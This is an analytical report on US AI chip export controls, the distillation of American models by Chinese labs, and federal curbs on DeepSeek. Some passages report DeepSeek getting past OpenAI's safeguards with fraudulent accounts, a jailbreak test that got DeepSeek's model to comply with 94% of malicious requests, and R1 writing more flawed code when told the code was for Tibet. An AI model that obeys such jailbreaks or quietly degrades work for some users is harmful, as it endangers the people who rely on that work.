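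The Chip Security Act, one of the measures attached to the defence bill, is a looser form of the Select Committee's proposal, which asked for a capability on the chip itself. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal or "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

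Rehman, who says he has no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. That is a fair criticism of scheduled audits, but Commerce could hold "periodic" audits at random times. The act applies to more chips than the committee's proposal did. Its effect will depend on which mechanism Commerce chooses.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, one of its members, apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia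 did not comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software called Fleet Intelligence. Faisal writes that the software can track processors for American government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when owners cooperate, but it doesn't show whether tracking would work against someone who tampers with the software.

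Security is a more serious objection. Nvidia has argued that hidden controls in a chip would help hackers. Supporters can answer that a location check doesn't need to be able to read data or switch the chip off, and that its code can be open to inspection. That removes the worst fear, but hackers could still attack the tracking software, and customers must trust that a later update won't let it do more.

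Foreign buyers may therefore prefer chips that Washington cannot track. China encouraged this worry in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A Chinese refusal does no harm if Washington already forbids China to buy the chip. The risk is in places such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where a rival such as Huawei could advertise untracked chips, though it would need enough of them to sell. Tracking could also help honest buyers there if it led BIS to approve their licences faster.

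### Renting chips abroad

A location check does not stop a Chinese company from using a chip remotely. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that Chinese-headquartered companies have needed a licence to buy advanced chips since November 2023, even for sites outside China. They could still rent the same chips because BIS did not count cloud computing services as exports, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

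The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, notes resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of such broad American authority over a cross-border service. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Faisal reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act, another measure bound for the defence bill, includes language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

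The November rule regulates the chips instead of the rental. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are going, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual because writing export rules is BIS's job.

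"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for single chips, or about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 total roughly 32 million points, 2.7 times the limit. The limit would have slowed that run but not prevented it, because 750 H800s could complete it in about five months instead of two. The rule affects larger models more because they need far more computation.

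BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres that work as one system. A Chinese laboratory could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but could run experiments or serve users. The restriction also depends on the exporter knowing about the Chinese customers, and a data centre might hide them behind another company. To make it harder for exporters to plead ignorance, the rule requires "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls a customer, as Johnson notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

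Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters mainly to owners who want to buy more American chips.

The rule covers much less than the committee had proposed, and it formally removed the Biden-era control on exporting model parameters. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar still welcomed it as "an important step".

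Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, normally leaves about six months between major releases. That gap could grow to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They also said the rule could push the next flagship model from its rival Z.ai into 2027. These forecasts came from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect. The one for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen under a rule with a threshold and a licensing process. Even so, the expected delay suggests that rented American chips are important to a leading Chinese laboratory.

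### Four chips and the tools that would find them

The proposals address different problems, as four example chips show. A buyer in Malaysia smuggles the first into China. The second stays in a Malaysian data centre, where a Chinese laboratory rents it. Nvidia bills the third to an office in Singapore and ships it to a data centre in the United States. The fourth is an H200 in China under an American licence, but its civilian buyer does work for the Chinese military.

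| Case | Location verification | End-user report | Reward for informers | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China | Yes, if officials investigate chips that stop answering | Only if somebody checks it | Yes | No |
| Rented in Malaysia | No | Yes, if it names the laboratory | Yes | Yes, above the limit |
| Billed in Singapore, used in the US | Confirms lawful use | Confirms lawful use | Nothing to report | Does not apply |
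| Licensed H200, military user | No | Only if the buyer admits it | Yes | No |

The new licence requirement for Malaysia could stop the first two chips before they leave, if BIS detected the deception in the application. It would not affect the third, because the requirement depends on where the chip goes, not who pays for it. The third chip is also the most likely to attract suspicion under the committee's reading of Nvidia's revenue.

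The fourth case is the hardest. The H200 is where the licence allows it to be, so a location check would show nothing wrong. The January 2026 rule, as published in the Federal Register, bars military uses and requires the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. Both conditions depend heavily on the buyer's honesty. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China, so a larger BIS budget would help less there than in Malaysia. The remaining options are informers and intelligence agencies, but an informer in China would run a far greater risk than one in Singapore, whatever the reward.

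### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, illustrates several of these problems. Tang reports that American authorities suspect it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence would have broken American rules, but renting them to Chinese customers abroad was widely thought to be lawful before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable.

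According to a timeline published by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Singapore says it has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have been sent elsewhere, and Malaysia is conducting its own inquiry. The American departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

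BIS had agents at Megaspeed's premises within about a year of opening the case, so a staff shortage does not fully explain what followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, in which case a bigger budget would not have helped.

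Congress is now examining what Nvidia knew. In *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*, dated 18 November, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked the company and the department for briefings on export compliance by 2 December. The Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee interviewed Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in November, on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Moolenaar alleged afterwards, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), that Teter could not give straight answers about export compliance and that the two men's accounts of chip diversion differed. The statement gives only Moolenaar's account and quotes none of the testimony.

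Moolenaar concluded that Congress must pass export-control legislation by the end of the year. The Chip Security Act might have helped investigators find any Megaspeed chips that left Malaysia. Its one-year deadline would leave Commerce less freedom to delay tracking for diplomatic reasons, but officials would still decide when to act on the tracking data.

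## Copied American models and imported Chinese ones

Chips were only part of the committee's explanation for DeepSeek's success. It also blamed distillation. A developer that uses this method sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, collects the answers and usually throws out the wrong ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time. The training software scores every prediction:

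penalty = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and about 0.1 if it was 90%. The software adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total penalty, so the student learns to write more like the teacher, including how it works through problems. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and reward the student for the good ones.

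Developers often distil their own models. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, and it released R1 under a licence that lets others do the same. OpenAI's terms, which the committee quoted, forbid customers to use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Distillation can therefore be legitimate or a breach of contract, depending on whose outputs the developer uses and what the owner allows.

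### Whether DeepSeek trained on American outputs

OpenAI told the Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs. It said they had also used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI also pointed to phrases and reasoning patterns in R1 that resembled those of its own models. That resemblance is weaker evidence, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on web pages could pick up its style.

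DeepSeek offered much the same explanation. Its engineers wrote in the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that some web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI models. They denied deliberately adding such answers in the final stage of V3's initial training. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Neither denial addresses the use of an OpenAI model as a grader.

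Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some of them Claude graded answers, a practice OpenAI had also described. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, but their similar reports make the charge more credible.

In September, the US government also accused DeepSeek of distillation in an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory is the best public support for the committee's claim that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models.

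However, the advisory is stronger evidence about DeepSeek's later conduct than about the original R1. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only in September of that year. These models could have helped only with later updates to R1 and V3. The others are GPT-4 and its variants, which do not reason at length before answering. The list omits OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek was the first to replicate.

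### How much the copying explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' AI development. They cite billions of tokens taken over millions of exchanges, but that total covers six companies, and they give no separate figure for DeepSeek. Even 10 billion tokens of copied output would be less than 0.1% of the text in V3's initial training. But volume is a poor guide to value, since 800,000 of DeepSeek's own examples were enough to turn small, ordinary models into capable reasoners. Anthropic counted almost a fifth as many exchanges.

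DeepSeek's experiment with a model called R1-Zero suggests that copying was not essential to R1's reasoning. The engineers gave V3's base model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct ones, without showing it any worked examples. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Copied reasoning cannot directly explain that gain, although the base model may have absorbed some during its earlier training.

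The finished R1 did learn from several thousand worked examples before this kind of training, and those examples could have included copied outputs. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples. But he said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested that it worked well enough without them.

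To measure how much the American models' outputs contributed, somebody would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. Only DeepSeek has the data to do that for R1. OpenAI, Anthropic and the three agencies have not published any estimate of how much of DeepSeek's ability came from copying, or how much time and money the copying saved.

### Whether it was unlawful

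Beyond breach of contract, the law is unsettled. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim, because American law protects human authorship and OpenAI's terms give its rights in the outputs to customers. Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps secret, and answers sold to any customer are hardly secret. Reasoning that OpenAI deliberately hid is more likely to qualify, particularly if DeepSeek obtained it by deception. Using false names and payment details might also be fraud. The committee's strongest legal argument therefore concerns how DeepSeek gained access, but the committee cited no source for that part of its account.

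*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the research institute IAPS, recommends that Congress remove some of the legal doubt by passing a law that would treat companies the government has identified as attackers as having engaged in significant trade secret theft. This provision would add little if existing law clearly covered distillation.

### What the government can do about distillation

Two later measures partly meet the committee's request for security standards. Section 1513 of the December 2025 defence law required the Pentagon to develop an AI security framework, but only for its own suppliers. The September advisory covers more companies but is voluntary. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers,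 perhaps without knowing it. Competition law may also discourage developers from sharing intelligence with rivals.

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information with developers, work out best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses. IAPS objects that the memorandum names no penalties. The memorandum also does not mention chip controls, although a company needs chips to train on what it has copied.

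The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that month, would add penalties. The government would identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. Officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply, and the President could freeze their American assets. As introduced, the bill provides for an Entity List vote only on attacks that take place after the government's first assessment, so DeepSeek's conduct before R1 could lead to frozen assets but not to a listing under this bill.

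Under the bill, unauthorised extraction counts as an attack if the user gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaches terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. A private company could therefore change which conduct risks federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The bill also applies beyond China, because it treats any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern". A Canadian university group that paid for an account under its own name and trained a research model on the outputs in breach of the terms would qualify, but an American group that did the same would not.

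The bill's supporters can reply that the law must refer to permission in some way, since permission separates legitimate distillation from the rest, and that officials need not punish every breach. But Congress could require deception as well as a breach, and the law would still cover the conduct that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April. It is not one of the three chip measures bound for the defence bill.

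Even if it passes, it may not stop the copying. Zhipu, the Chinese laboratory also known as Z.ai, is already on the Entity List, yet the NSA, CISA and FBI say it had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The outputs are also cheap, since a billion tokens would cost $10,000 at an illustrative $10 per million. Developers have to show their models' answers to paying customers, so they can make copying slower and riskier but cannot prevent it.

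### DeepSeek's app and its open weights

DeepSeek's app and website send users' prompts to its servers in China. Its models are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models elsewhere. An American company that runs R1 on its own servers need not send any prompts to DeepSeek. The committee's finding about user data therefore applies to DeepSeek's own services, not to every product built on its models.

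Even for the website, the link to China Mobile is weaker than the committee implied. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that outside academics had confirmed Feroot's discovery of the code. The researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. Eight days after the committee's report, South Korea's privacy regulator provided better evidence of data sharing. It announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. This finding does not show that data went to the Chinese state.

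Censorship works differently, because part of it is in the model. The 85% figure comes from Promptfoo, an American company that makes software for testing AI. Promptfoo wrote questions on topics that are sensitive in China, used AI to expand them into a set of 1,360, and counted 1,156 refusals from R1. Many of the refusals were stock statements of the Chinese government's position. The test is good evidence that R1 avoids such topics, but the exact percentage depends on which questions Promptfoo chose and doesn't measure how R1 handles ordinary requests.

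A US government evaluation shows that some of the bias remains when the model runs outside China. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested downloaded DeepSeek models on its own servers. The models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. In a test that had little to do with censorship, testers used a common technique for getting around safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The department had a stake in the result because it also promotes American AI exports, but other researchers can check the findings by running the same models.

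The security firm CrowdStrike found a subtler problem in November 2025. When it asked R1 to write code without any political context, 19% of the results had severe security flaws, but the figure rose to 27% when it told R1 the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the party line than deliberate sabotage. A buyer can retrain an open model to remove such behaviour, but must first know what to look for. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship.

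### Bans on government use

Before the committee acted, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek on government devices by February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The committee's proposed federal ban would cover every Chinese model, but the federal government has so far concentrated on DeepSeek.

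The December 2025 defence law restricted DeepSeek at the Pentagon and on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the department published it only on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. The order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

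The order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models, even if they run entirely in the United States. The department's main argument, that prompts may reach China, does not apply to products that run only there. The department also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a reason to test them but not evidence of either. The order cites a House select committee report and a security firm's study of DeepSeek's iPhone app that the committee had also used, so it is not fully independent confirmation of the committee's findings.

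An agency could comply with the order by replacing DeepSeek with a model from Alibaba or Moonshot. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would prevent this by banning AI models from all countries the government classes as foreign adversaries. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (19 October 2026), Moolenaar was still describing what the act would do "if passed".

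### American companies that use Chinese models

By then the committee was also worried about private companies' use of Chinese models. In April 2026 it opened a joint investigation with the House Committee on Homeland Security, and the two Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November. They found that American companies already widely used Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that were hard to track. They examined three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The companies used the models for tasks such as customer service and programming.

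The joint report repeats the committee's earlier charge about China's market strategy and blames distillation for much of China's progress. But it also concedes that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, a problem that a ban on government purchases does not address.

The investigators examined only three companies, but there is other evidence of demand for Chinese models. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. But most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from them directly, so OpenRouter's figures do not represent the whole market.

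The chairmen now want the government to help build American open-weight models by giving developers access to federal computers and using the models itself. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help agencies apply the DeepSeek order, since a supplier may not know which model its software provider used. Another proposal would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond the 2025 ban. The Trump administration has considered a milder step, requiring companies to publicly disclose that they use Chinese models.

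The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if Beijing restricts later versions, and one that rents a model online can often switch quickly. A model is harder to replace once a company has retrained it on its own data and built products around it.

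Purchasing rules also cannot stop criminals from using the models. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. American open-weight models could carry the same risk, and Chinese laboratories could freely download and learn from them. The model theft bill would not stop the laboratories from doing so, because it protects only closed models.
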